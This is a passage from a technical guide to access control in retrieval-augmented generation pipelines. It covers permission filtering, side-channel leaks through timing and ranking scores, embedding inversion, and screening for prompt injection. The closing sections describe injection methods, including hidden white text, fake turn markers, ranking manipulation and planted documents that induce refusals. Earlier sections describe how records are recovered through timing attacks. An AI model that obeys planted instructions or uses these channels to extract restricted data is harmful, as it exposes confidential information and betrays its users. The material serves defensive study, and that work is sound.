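In a separate test of 1,000 queries, the split arrangement leaked another tenant's documents in 0.2% of cases, and the single database leaked none. But Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the filter bugs that caused those leaks, so the 0.2% depends on the bugs they chose and doesn't show how often real systems leak. They also simulated the separate systems with two PostgreSQL tables.

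The query they print lists the tenant and the permitted users as ordinary search conditions, which a programmer has to write out each time, so it isn't row-level security in the strict sense. Their claim that nobody can forget the filter is true of a policy attached to the table, like the one above, but not of that query.

### Asking a relationship service

OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source services that store relationships and compute permissions from them. SpiceDB follows the design of Zanzibar, which Google built to manage access to products such as Docs and Drive. The example firm would record that the lawyer is a viewer of a folder and that a contract belongs to that folder. The service can then determine that the lawyer may view the contract.

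This makes permissions easy to change. To remove the lawyer, the firm deletes one relationship, whereas with stored lists the ingestion program has to rewrite all 90 chunks. For this reason, Darapaneni and colleagues call stored metadata brittle when policies change often.

The pipeline can consult the authorization service before or after the search, and OpenFGA's guide describes a call for each. The first returns the ID of every document a user may view, and the pipeline passes those IDs to the database as a filter. The second checks a batch of search results. Filtering first suits the lawyer, whose folder holds a few contracts, but it works less well for the head of legal, whose list would include every contract in the firm.

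Maheshwar (2026), in *RAG with Access Control*, shows a revocation taking effect. A user called Kim may view two documents and asks how many paid holidays there are, and the model answers 50. The program then deletes Kim's relationship to the holiday document and looks up the permitted list again. This time the model replies that its context doesn't mention holidays, although nothing in the index has changed. (Maheshwar works for AuthZed, the company behind SpiceDB, and an example with two documents can't show how the service performs at scale.)

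Permission changes take effect immediately only if the firm manages permissions in the search service itself. If permissions come from SharePoint, a program has to copy each change to the service, which applies the old permissions until then.

### Summaries and graph links

When the pipeline splits a contract, each chunk should inherit the contract's list of readers. Arceo and Narsing attach ownership during ingestion, so no chunk enters the index without it.

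When a pipeline derives text from several documents, it should store each document's access list with that text and require the user to pass every list. For example, a summary of two contracts from different folders should be visible only to people who may read both. Merging the two lists would expose the summary to people who may read only one of the contracts. Keeping only the entries that appear on both lists would wrongly exclude a lawyer whom one list names directly and the other admits through a group.

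Some pipelines also build a knowledge graph, in which people, companies and other things are points joined by links. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines graphs whose points and links carry written descriptions, which a search returns along with ordinary text. At the example firm, a supplier's description might combine an address from the supplier records with a sentence from a contract about a legal dispute. A finance clerk is allowed to read only the address. The builder should therefore keep a separate description for each source and show it only to people who are allowed to read that source.

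The search also has to check permissions as it follows links, because a permitted entry can lead to a forbidden one. Xu and colleagues cite a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks permissions at every step, but it needs accurate labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, reports that protection for searches that combine vectors and graphs remains vulnerable when 5 to 10% of the documents' labels are wrong.

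### Revoked permissions and out-of-date indexes

Suppose the ingestion program copies permissions at 2 a.m. each day, and at 9 a.m. the head of legal removes the lawyer from the folder. SharePoint stops the lawyer from opening the contract, but the index keeps the old permissions for another 17 hours, so the assistant can still quote the contract to the lawyer.

Microsoft acknowledges this drawback of stored lists, and its customer accepted a limited delay. Microsoft recommends running ingestion more often for sensitive content, or having SharePoint trigger a new run whenever a permission changes.

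Changes to a group's membership don't have to wait for ingestion. The index stores the group's ID, not its members, so removing someone takes effect the next time the application looks up that person's groups. A firm that grants access through groups will therefore have fewer out-of-date permissions than one that names individuals, as the example firm does for payroll.

Budigi and Sirigiri's single database eliminates the delay between a metadata update and the matching vector update, which averaged 3.54 milliseconds when the two were stored separately. That improvement hardly matters if the permissions themselves arrive from SharePoint hours late.

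A live check against the source helps more. The pipeline filters by the stored lists, then confirms that the user may still open each of the final documents before adding its text to the context. Five results need at most five lookups. The check removes documents that the lawyer has lost access to, but it can't add ones that the lawyer gained access to this morning, because the stored lists still exclude them. For payroll and contracts, this protection is worth a short delay on every question, but the travel policy doesn't need it.

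When a document is deleted, some indexes only mark its vectors as deleted without erasing them. Liu and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed text from such vectors. The permission filter can't protect these vectors from someone who copies the index files, so the firm should rebuild the index after removing anything highly sensitive.

### Filtering before, during or after the search

An exact search compares the question with every vector. Large databases usually save time with approximate nearest-neighbour search, in which the index links each vector to similar ones. The search follows these links towards the question and examines only a small part of the collection. HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) is a widely used index of this kind.

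Pre-filtering applies permissions before or during the search. If the database first picks out the 90 chunks the lawyer may read, it can compare the question with each of them quickly and without missing any matches. This takes longer for someone who may read thousands of chunks. Following links among only the permitted chunks would be faster, but some of them may be connected only through forbidden chunks, so the search can miss good matches.

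Post-filtering ignores permissions during the search, then deletes any chunks the user isn't allowed to read. Many databases instead filter during the search. They follow links through forbidden chunks but add only permitted ones to the results, and continue until they have enough.

| When the filter runs | Effect on recall | Effect on speed | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | None, if the database then compares every permitted chunk | Slower as the permitted set grows | Users with few documents |
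| During the search | Usually small | Slower when few chunks are permitted | Large collections with mixed permissions |
| After the search | Large when the user may read little | Almost none, unless the pipeline fetches extra chunks | Users who may read most of the collection |

Row-level security doesn't determine whether the filter runs before or after the vector search. Budigi and Sirigiri used version 0.6.0 of pgvector, the extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. In that version, a search through an HNSW index collects 40 candidates by default and only then applies the other conditions, which is post-filtering inside the database. With 20 tenants of equal size, about two of the 40 candidates would belong to the tenant making the query. PostgreSQL can avoid this by choosing a different index, but Budigi and Sirigiri don't report recall, so some of their fast queries may have returned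 too few results.

Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can keep searching until enough rows pass the filter, but this setting is off by default. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector as a database that filters inside the search, and builders who follow their advice should turn the setting on.

### How many chunks to fetch

If a user is allowed to read a fraction p of the chunks, and permission is unrelated to relevance, then fetching n chunks yields np permitted ones on average. The chance of getting none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

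The lawyer may read 1% of the contracts. When the lawyer asks about indemnity clauses, permission really is almost unrelated to relevance, because most contracts have such a clause and the lawyer's folder is no likelier to rank highly than the other 99. If the pipeline fetches 25 chunks and then filters them:

- average number of permitted chunks: 25 × 0.01 = 0.25
- chance of no permitted chunks: 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

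The assistant finds nothing for 78% of such questions, even though the lawyer's folder contains the answer. The search must fetch 500 chunks to return an average of five that the lawyer is permitted to read. Even then, 44% of searches return fewer than five. Reducing that share to 5% requires fetching about 915 chunks, a tenth of all the contracts.

OpenFGA advises fetching two to three times as many chunks as the model needs before filtering by permission. If the model needs five, that means fetching at most 15. This works for someone who may read half the collection, since they would get fewer than five only 6% of the time, but a lawyer who may read 1% of it would get 0.15 chunks on average.

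Post-filtering works better when people ask mostly about their own work. An engineer's questions tend to match engineering documents, which engineers are allowed to read, so the filter removes few of the top results.

Arceo and Narsing measured the loss of recall on a database that could filter only after the search. They fetched five times as many chunks as they needed and recorded Recall@5, the share of relevant chunks that appear in the top five results.

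| Chunks in the collection | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Each value is exactly 100 divided by the size of the collection. Real searches rarely give such a neat result, so the synthetic set-up probably explains the curve better than the filter does. Fetching a fixed 100 chunks from a random ranking would produce it, but fetching five times the five results gives only 25. Alternatively, 5% of the chunks may have counted as relevant at every size. Five results can cover all 5 relevant chunks in a collection of 100 but only 5 of the 2,500 in a collection of 50,000, so recall would have fallen in the same way without any filter. Arceo and Narsing don't describe the set-up in enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

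A larger collection doesn't reduce recall this way if the user's share of it stays the same. Someone allowed to read a third of the chunks gets about eight permitted ones from a fetch of 25, whether the collection holds 1,000 chunks or 50,000. The figure of 0.002 is therefore a poor forecast for any real firm. Arceo and Narsing's advice to filter inside the search is still sound, because the lawyer's case supports it even without their data.

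### Where post-filtered text ends up

Post-filtering keeps forbidden text from the model if the pipeline filters the search results before sending them on, as OpenFGA's guide and Maheshwar's code both do. The common objection that post-filtering comes too late to protect anything is correct only when a pipeline builds the context first and filters afterwards, for example by deleting forbidden sources from a finished answer. Pan (2026), in *Vector Store Access Control*, calls post-filtering "security theater" and writes that by the time the filter removes forbidden documents, "they're already in the model's context window". However, the pipeline Pan describes filters the results before the model receives them.

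Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context on 86.1% of queries. If the filter worked and ran before the context was assembled, that figure must count text that reached the application but not the model.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees that people in this debate tend to confuse. Context exclusion means the model never sees a forbidden item. Slot noninterference means a forbidden item never displaces a permitted one from the results. Post-filtering before context assembly provides only context exclusion, so the lawyer's search stays confidential but often comes back empty.

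Microsoft and Darapaneni and colleagues make a better objection, which is that the forbidden text has already reached the application. It may end up in a log or a crash report, or go to a reranker run by another company. A single bug in the filter could also send it to the model. (Post-filtering inside a database can leak information even when it works, through side channels that *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) exploits.)

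A builder can reduce the first risk by fetching text only after checking permissions. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the search returns only document identifiers. A separate program checks these against the policy, and the pipeline then fetches the text of the permitted documents.

Post-filtering is most useful as a second check after a pre-filter, because few forbidden results are left to remove and recall hardly drops. Darapaneni and colleagues combine the two in their insurance example and put the most restricted documents in a separate collection. The live check against SharePoint is also a post-filter of this kind.

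### Letting a model decide who may read

Maintaining access lists is tedious, and a language model could in principle judge access from a description of each role. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues built such a system in *ARBITER* (2025). One model checks whether a question suits the user's role, answers it, and then checks whether the answer suits the role. A smaller model checks the answer against the retrieved text.

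They tested it on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each class of character may use only certain spells. The test had 389 questions, of which the system should block 261 and answer 128. They compared the system with a static filter that matched the user's role against each spell's tags.

| | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, best of four models | 85% | 0.89 |
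| Static filter, range across the same models | 90–92% | 0.93–0.94 |

The F1 score combines the share of blocked questions that should have been blocked with the share of forbidden questions that the system caught. The two systems have similar F1 scores, but the detailed results imply that ARBITER, with its best model, let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions, while the static filter let through about 5. ARBITER wrongly refused about 35 legitimate questions, and the static filter about 32.

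The static filter's errors came from the search missing the right spell or the model answering from what it already knew about the game, not from failures of matching. A model wouldn't already know a firm's payroll unless the firm had trained it on the payroll. Lorenzo and colleagues used small models that run on a firm's own hardware, the largest listed at 14 billion parameters, and didn't measure the delay that the extra checks add.

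Thornton and colleagues tested newer and larger models on a different task, which was to write the permission lists in advance. They created 105 documents for a fictional clinic, along with 24 people who might request them, and wrote the correct permissions by hand. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two configurations, then labelled the same documents. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78 to 86% of documents, but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23 to 80%.

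When the filter used the models' labels, it wrongly released a document in 9 to 64 of the 2,520 possible requests. When the models labelled the documents five times from identical instructions, 13 to 124 decisions changed. Neither taking a majority vote of the five runs nor using a larger model reliably helped. One person wrote the reference labels, so another expert might have disagreed with some of them, but that wouldn't explain why the models' labels changed between runs.

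Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's text shows what it is about but doesn't determine who may read it. The head of legal decided that the lawyer should see one folder, but the contracts don't record that decision.

Models do much better when the rule is available and they only have to apply it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents establish that they are authorised before they read restricted records. On 12 access-gated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 86.1% of runs unaided and every run when its instructions included a checklist. This suggests that such a model could be a useful extra check. But if the pipeline already has the rule, ordinary code can apply it faster and will give the same answer every time. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) likewise argues that authorisation should be deterministic and stay outside the language model.

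### Removing sensitive passages from permitted documents

A permission filter usually allows or denies whole documents. A lawyer who may read a contract may read all of it, including a director's home address in the signature block, even when the question is about the notice period. A list of permitted readers cannot keep the address out of the model's context while still letting the lawyer search the rest of the contract.

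A model can help find details such as home addresses, because that task depends only on the text. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends redaction, replacing names with pseudonyms, and giving the model only the details that the answer needs. If redaction depends on who is asking, as with salary figures, the model should only find the figures, and the firm's policy should determine which users see them.

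The evidence on redaction is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that one method of removing names and other identifying details reduced recall by up to 35%, and that another still leaked some private information. Checking only the finished answer gives weaker protection. In their own experiment, a filter on the output eliminated long passages copied from the source, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. Redaction should therefore happen before the text enters the model's context.

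It should also come after the permission filter. If the model then misses an address, only someone who could already open the contract will see it.

The same ability can help the firm maintain its lists. A model could flag documents that look highly sensitive but are open to all staff, and the owner could then correct the permissions. Thornton and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a similar division of work in which a model drafts the descriptive labels and a responsible person approves the list of readers.

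## What a shared index can reveal despite its filter

Suppose one of 100 contract folders concerns a secret takeover code-named Heron. A lawyer who can open half the folders, but not this one, overhears the name and asks the assistant about it. The search fetches 25 chunks and then removes those the lawyer may not see. Normally about 12 remain, and the assistant lists them as sources. This time it lists none, so the 25 chunks that best matched the question all came from folders closed to the lawyer. The filter worked correctly, but the lawyer can now guess that the firm has a file on Heron.

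Post-filtering causes the leak, because anything that depends on the unfiltered results can carry information about them. Here it was the number of results, but response time or ranking scores can also reveal information. Security researchers call this a side channel. Most earlier attacks of this kind could only confirm a guess, such as whether a certain name occurs in hidden data. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) recovered whole records they had no way of guessing.

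### Response times in PostgreSQL

Row-level security in PostgreSQL can act as a post-filter, although its designers didn't intend it to. Checking permissions first often stops the database from using its indexes, so it has to read the whole table. To avoid this, PostgreSQL can run simple comparisons, such as "equals" or "less than", through an index first and then apply the policy to the matching rows. A query that matches only hidden rows therefore takes slightly longer to return nothing than one that matches no rows, because PostgreSQL has to check the policy.

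Someone who can send such queries and time them can therefore find out whether any hidden row has a value in a given range. Halving the range and testing again narrows it down. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and 2³⁰ is just over a billion, so about 30 tests are enough to find one. All 30 have to be right, which makes the accuracy of each test important:

- at 99.9% accuracy per test, 0.999³⁰ ≈ 97% of attempts succeed
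- at 99% accuracy per test, 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% succeed

(This treats errors as independent, which is only roughly true because the database caches data between queries.)

Espiritu and Cash measured the attack's accuracy on a mock hospital database with one million patient rows and 10,000 doctors, each of whom could see only one clinic's patients. The attacker was a doctor with permission to run read-only queries. Espiritu and Cash tested two versions of the policy, one that looks up the doctor's clinic in another table and one that reads it from a value the application sets for the session. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

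| Policy | Timings of each query | Idle server | Half-loaded server | Server at 95% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the clinic in a table | 1 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Looks up the clinic in a table | 4 | 100.0% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Reads a session setting | 1 | 72.7% | 57.1% | 50.5% |
| Reads a session setting | 8 | 95.6% | 71.9% | 60.2% |

The example firm's policy for chunks reads the user's groups from a session setting, so it resembles the harder target. This is lucky, but it doesn't protect the firm, because an attacker can make up for the difficulty by repeating the measurement more often.

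With the table lookup, the attack recovered 99.99% of the million social security numbers in two and a half hours, using about 40 million queries. Espiritu and Cash then added conditions to the queries to find which values belonged together, and correctly reassembled all 100,000 records in a sample. Encrypting the database's files made no difference, and moving the attacker about 3,000 kilometres away lowered accuracy on an idle server only to 99.8%. The setup did favour the attacker in other ways, because the data fitted in memory, there was no load balancer between the attacker and the server, and the number of queries was unlimited.

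They also found that sorting each index by clinic first, and rewriting the policy so that PostgreSQL can use that order, stops the database from reading other clinics' rows. The attacker's accuracy fell to between 49% and 53% with both changes but stayed at 100% with only one. This fix suits tables in which each row has one owner, but not the firm's contracts, because a chunk with a list of permitted groups has no single owner to sort by.

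### Ranking scores in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

For keyword searches, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two closely related search engines, calculate a word's weight from its rarity:

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of chunks in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Both counts include chunks that the user may not read. Suppose an engineer may read one chunk that mentions Heron, in an index of 50,000. The word's weight is 10.4 if no other chunk contains it and 9.9 if one hidden chunk does. An engineer who can see the scores can tell which.

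Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, says in its documentation that its document-level security doesn't affect the statistics used for scoring. In a preview of newer documentation, Elastic adds that restricted users could learn words that occur only in hidden documents and count the documents that contain them.

An attacker who looks up one word at a time must know which words to try. Espiritu and Cash found that autocomplete queries remove this requirement. Their scores depend on whether any hidden word begins with the letters typed so far, so an attacker can extend a word letter by letter. Some autocomplete indexes also store short sequences of words, which can be recovered the same way. From 1,000 emails of the energy company Enron, the attack recovered every indexed word and every sequence of up to four words in six hours, using about 32 million queries. In a trial with ten emails,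 joining overlapping sequences restored long passages that had gaps but kept their meaning.

This was close to a best case for the attacker, who could see scores and add documents to the index while the emails stayed unchanged. If the example firm's mailbox shared an index with other sources, anyone could easily add documents to that index by emailing the mailbox. Elastic told Espiritu and Cash that it considered the problem low priority.

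Vector scores don't have this weakness, because cosine similarity depends only on the question and the chunk, but a reranker can reintroduce it. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory store for AI agents whose reranker raised a document's score if it mentioned the same people or things as other documents in the pool. The permission filter ran after the reranker, so one user's private documents changed the scores and ranking of another user's documents. The developers fixed this by filtering before reranking, which is the right order for any pipeline.

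### Whether a chat window is protection enough

Most employees will never query the database directly. They type a question, the application turns it into one fixed kind of search, and the model takes a few seconds to answer. The user sees no scores, and the model's response time varies enough that it would hide a tiny difference in search time. Espiritu and Cash acknowledge that their attacks are strongest when the attacker can write queries directly, and they didn't test whether reconstruction works through an application that offers only a few fixed queries. Their results are therefore not evidence that an engineer could extract a salary by chatting with the assistant.

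This is a good reply as long as the interface is narrow. But the Heron leak requires only a chat window, and interfaces tend to widen. A firm might add an autocomplete box to the same index, return scores through a programming interface, or give an analyst a database login. An agent that writes its own database queries comes close to giving every user direct access. According to Espiritu and Cash, earlier researchers showed that the older, word-guessing attack was practical against a live product, GitHub's code search, which anyone could query through a public interface.

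Someone who breaks into the application is a lesser concern here because they can claim membership in any group and so don't need a side channel.

### Accounts that pool their results

Some retrieval designs add random noise to the similarity scores before choosing the top k, so that the results don't reveal whether a particular document is in the index. Under a privacy budget of ε, adding or removing one document can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 but nearly nine million when ε is 16, so a budget that large hardly limits anything.

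Providers tend to set a privacy budget ε for each account. Burnat (2026) points out in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* that people can combine what their accounts receive. Averaging the results of k accounts shrinks the noise by a factor of √k, so the group's effective budget is about √k × ε. Ten accounts with a budget of 1 each have a joint budget of about 3.2.

Burnat tested this on an index with 50 background documents, where the attackers repeatedly sent the same query and counted how often a target document appeared in the top five. Burnat measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attackers' count is higher in a random trial with the document present than in one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. At a budget of 16 per account, the AUC rose from 0.598 with one account to 0.814 with twenty.

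The danger looks much smaller in an index of realistic size. With a million passages, the AUC for what users could see rose only from 0.500 to 0.539. Burnat's test also had no permission filter among users of the same index. If a pre-filter removes a forbidden document before scoring, the accounts can't be used to detect it. Accounts that belong to another tenant can't be used to detect it either, unless a fault lets them search the index.

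A provider that does rely on noise should set the budget for the largest group it expects to collude. For twenty accounts to stay within a joint budget of 1, each can have a budget of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22. Detecting such groups is less reliable than setting the budget this way. Burnat's detector, which looks for accounts with similar queries, caught every group in its tests, but a group that varies its queries enough will get past it.

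### Turning vectors back into text

Someone who can copy the vector store doesn't have to go through the search. A trained model can guess the text behind a vector, embed the guess, and revise it until the two vectors nearly match. Some firms still treat vectors as safe to store where they wouldn't store the documents, because a vector looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this on 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

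| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Many of the inexact reconstructions were also close in meaning to the original texts. The 2023 work that introduced the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly at its best setting. Chunks are usually longer than any of these texts, and Elaasar and Lopes used only one form of the attack, so their figures don't predict how much text a thief would recover from a real store.

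Results on longer texts vary. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from the vectors of 98 Wikipedia biographies. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand, probably because the attack model was trained on ordinary prose. A model trained on clinical notes might do better.

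It is safest to assume that anyone who can read the vector store can read the documents. In most pipelines this changes little, because the text is stored with the vectors anyway. It matters for a firm that keeps the text on its own servers and sends only the vectors to an outside vendor.

It also matters for deleted documents, whose vectors can remain in older backups even after the firm rebuilds the index. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when the firm deletes the record, which makes the copies in backups useless. In their tests this cut recovery to zero, but it fails if a copy of the key remains on disk.

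Methods that disguise the vectors with less computation are less effective. Adding noise hides the vectors' meaning, but the search relies on that meaning too. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses another proposal, multiplying every vector by a secret number, because an attacker can undo it by rescaling the vectors to a standard length.

### Separating tenants by transforming their vectors

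A more ambitious approach builds the permissions into the vectors. Each group of readers gets a secret transformation, such as a rotation R, which the pipeline applies to that group's documents and queries. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so Rq · Rd = q · d and searches within the group work as before. A query rotated for engineering and a payroll page rotated for finance point in unrelated directions, so their similarity is close to zero and the page doesn't reach the top k.

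*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three published schemes of this kind and a combination of two of them. On medical documents divided among nine access policies, an unprotected search returned at least one forbidden chunk for every query. All the schemes eliminated forbidden chunks from the results, with little loss of search quality.

Keeping results apart was easier than keeping the vectors secret. A rotation is a fixed calculation, so anyone with enough pairs of original and rotated vectors can work it out. With 200 to 400 pairs, Nouyep and colleagues recovered the original vectors well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten results. An attacker could then try to turn those vectors back into text. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, an attacker could also forge queries that retrieved another group's documents. Even without any pairs, clustering the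 stored vectors revealed almost perfectly which documents belonged to the same group.

The first two attacks assume a strong opponent, a user who obtains pairs from the target group with help from the database provider. Forgery also requires sending queries straight to the database, which the server would prevent by authenticating each query. The clustering attack requires only access to the stored vectors, which the provider always has. Nouyep and colleagues know of no commercial product that uses the implementations they tested. A firm offered a similar product should use it to supplement the permission filter and still restrict who can read the store.

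### When to use a separate index

Separate indexes close the timing and scoring channels, as Espiritu and Cash note, because a query never touches another group's data. They cost more to run, so the firm should use them only for material that needs them.

If it would do harm for users to learn that a certain name or number occurs in a document they can't open, that document belongs in a separate index that only its permitted readers can search. Other documents can share an index, provided that users can reach it only through the assistant and the permission filter runs before ranking. If users can write their own queries or see scores, they may be able to recover far more than a single word, so any confidential material that some of them aren't allowed to read needs a separate index.

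Separate indexes need separate statistics, stored files and credentials. Two namespaces that share word counts can still leak information through scores, and anyone with a key that opens both indexes can read the vectors in each.

At the example firm, payroll gets its own index under this rule. Most contracts can share one, because learning that another folder contains an indemnity clause does no harm when the reader is a lawyer at the firm. The Heron folder should move to its own index, since the name alone reveals the secret.

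## Screening retrieved text for injected instructions

A separate index for payroll does nothing about the forged payment notice in the shared mailbox, but a content screen might catch it.

### Screening at storage or at retrieval

A screen that runs when documents are stored scans each one once. It can be slow because no user is waiting, and a person can check whatever it flags before the text becomes searchable. But nobody has asked a question yet, so the screen can't determine which instructions belong. "Send the signed form to Anna by Friday" is harmless in an email about a contract but odd in a list of hotel prices.

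*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it matters to give a filter the user's question. The researchers trained a filter without the question and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office tasks while reading emails and files that may contain planted instructions. The filter stopped every attack, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones that the tasks needed.

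A screen that runs at retrieval can take the question into account and check text that was never indexed, such as a web page fetched a moment ago. But it adds a delay to every question, and its mistakes directly affect the user's answer.

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one classifier, Meta's Prompt-Guard, in both places. Their attack planted documents that led a model to refuse harmless questions, though the documents contained no instruction to refuse. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on three sets of questions.

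| Question set | No screen | Screen at storage | Screen at retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.3% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| MS MARCO | 68.5% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 76.0% | 83.1% |

Screening at retrieval made results slightly worse on two of the sets. Li and colleagues suggest that the classifier removed genuine evidence and left the planted document, so the model had less evidence against it. Their storage test screened only new uploads, so it could not remove genuine evidence in this way, and the table therefore makes screening at storage look better than it is.

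The example firm should screen text from the mailbox and the contracts both at storage and at retrieval, because outsiders write much of it. Human review and checks that need little compute suit storage, while a filter that uses the user's question suits retrieval. Whenever the firm updates its storage screen, it should rerun it on the chunks it has already stored.

### Removing hidden text and markup

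Most programs that extract text from an email ignore colour, so the forged notice's white-on-white instruction reaches the model, but a reviewer who opens the message doesn't see it. The ingestion program should drop text that a reader couldn't see, such as text in the background colour, in a font of size zero or in a web page's comments, and record what it dropped so that a reviewer can check it. Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack, because many marketing emails hide a line of preview text.

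Metadata needs screening too. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built pages that read naturally but had search terms packed into hidden fields. Keyword search ranked all of these pages in its top ten. An index of only the visible text would have excluded the hidden terms.

Attackers sometimes plant text that imitates the markers between turns in a conversation, so that the model treats what follows as a new request. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that faking a finished answer this way raised the attack's success rate from 71% to 95%. Few business documents need such markers, and a simple program can strip them.

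Structured data such as JSON, a common format for passing records between programs, should be split into its parts before screening, because a filter that rewrites the whole record can leave it unreadable to the next program. Wang, Chen and colleagues filter each name and value separately and then rebuild the record.

These steps only remove the easy ways to hide an instruction. The outsider could still write it in ordinary black type, because the clerk will probably never open the email.

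### Dropping the whole chunk

The tricks that lift a hostile page up the rankings leave traces. SearchInject looks for those traces as well as for instructions. For each question and page, it computes three numbers:

- r, the page's relevance according to the search engine;
- a, signs of search abuse, such as a title stuffed with the question's words, heavy repetition or text copied from another source;
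- i, how closely the wording resembles an instruction, judged from short runs of words and letters.

It combines them into one risk score:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and the program learns b and the weights β from examples. The last two terms let signs of abuse or instruction count differently on a highly relevant page than on one that barely matches.

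Zhou and colleagues then used a separate set of examples to choose the score above which the screen removes a page. They picked the threshold that caught the most hostile pages while removing no more than 0.5% of clean ones. At that threshold, 0.973853, the screen caught 80.4% of hostile pages and removed 0.498% of clean ones. The score isn't a calibrated probability, so 0.97 doesn't mean 97% certain. The threshold is also specific to one trained model and doesn't carry over to others.

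Removing pages could leave the language model short of evidence, so the screen refills the list. It goes down the top 100 results in order, skips any page above the threshold, and stops when it has accepted ten. For example, when it removes the second and seventh results, the eleventh and twelfth replace them if they pass. Refilling can occasionally let in a hostile page that ranked below tenth.

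The test used 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 questions. For each question, Zhou and colleagues built four hostile pages, each with a different ranking trick, for a total of 1,200 cases per search method. Exposure is the share of cases in which the hostile page reached the top ten results. They measured ranking quality on a clean copy of the collection, using a standard scale from 0 to 1.

| Search method | Exposure without screen | Exposure with screen | Clean items removed | Ranking quality |
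|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% | 0.660 → 0.658 |
| Latent semantic analysis, an older search by meaning | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% | 0.300 → 0.299 |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% | 0.461 → 0.459 |

This is a large fall for a tiny loss of quality. Neither signal did as well alone. Screening on search abuse gave similar exposure but cut ranking quality by 0.111, and screening on instructions left exposure at 42%. (Zhou and colleagues didn't set these versions to the same rate of false removals, so the comparison is rough.)

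The screen succeeded partly because it had seen all four ranking tricks in training, though not the particular instructions in the test, and because nobody changed the pages to get past it. The test didn't include the neural embedding models that most current pipelines use. The rate of false removals exceeded the 0.5% limit with every search method, so a firm that sets a limit on sample data should expect to exceed it in use.

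### Why lower exposure may not mean fewer hijacks

The number of hijacks depends on two things:

hijacks = exposures × share of exposures that end in a hijack

Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 941 exposures without the screen and 158 with it, as in the keyword test, and that a tenth of the 941 exposures (94) end in a hijack. If the pages that pass the screen are as persuasive as those it removes, hijacks fall to 16. If the screen mostly removes crude pages that would have failed anyway, and half of the remaining 158 succeed, hijacks fall only to 79.

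Pages with instructions phrased as ordinary questions or conversation got through most often. Under combined search, one such type still reached the top ten results half the time.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure hijacks with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 104 attacks that all reached the top five retrieved results. The screen removed 83 of the hostile pages. But they couldn't confirm that either model had followed a planted instruction even without the screen, so there were no confirmed hijacks for it to reduce. They had also set the rules for counting a hijack after seeing some of the data. They conclude that their study shows lower exposure but can't be used to estimate any fall in hijacks.

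### Cutting out the suspicious span

A screen can drop a forged notice entirely without losing anything useful. Dropping everything does more harm when an attacker has planted one sentence in a long document that staff need, such as a draft contract. DataFilter, a filter built by Wang, Chen and colleagues, removes only the planted words.

The filter is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that takes the user's request and the retrieved text and returns the text without the injection. To train it, Wang, Chen and colleagues took about 19,000 ordinary examples of a request with accompanying text and inserted the request from one example into the text of another. The filter had to return the original text. They also included untouched examples to teach it to copy clean text in full. Early versions sometimes kept writing after deleting an injection and invented the rest of the document, so some training texts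 stop abruptly and the filter has to stop there too.

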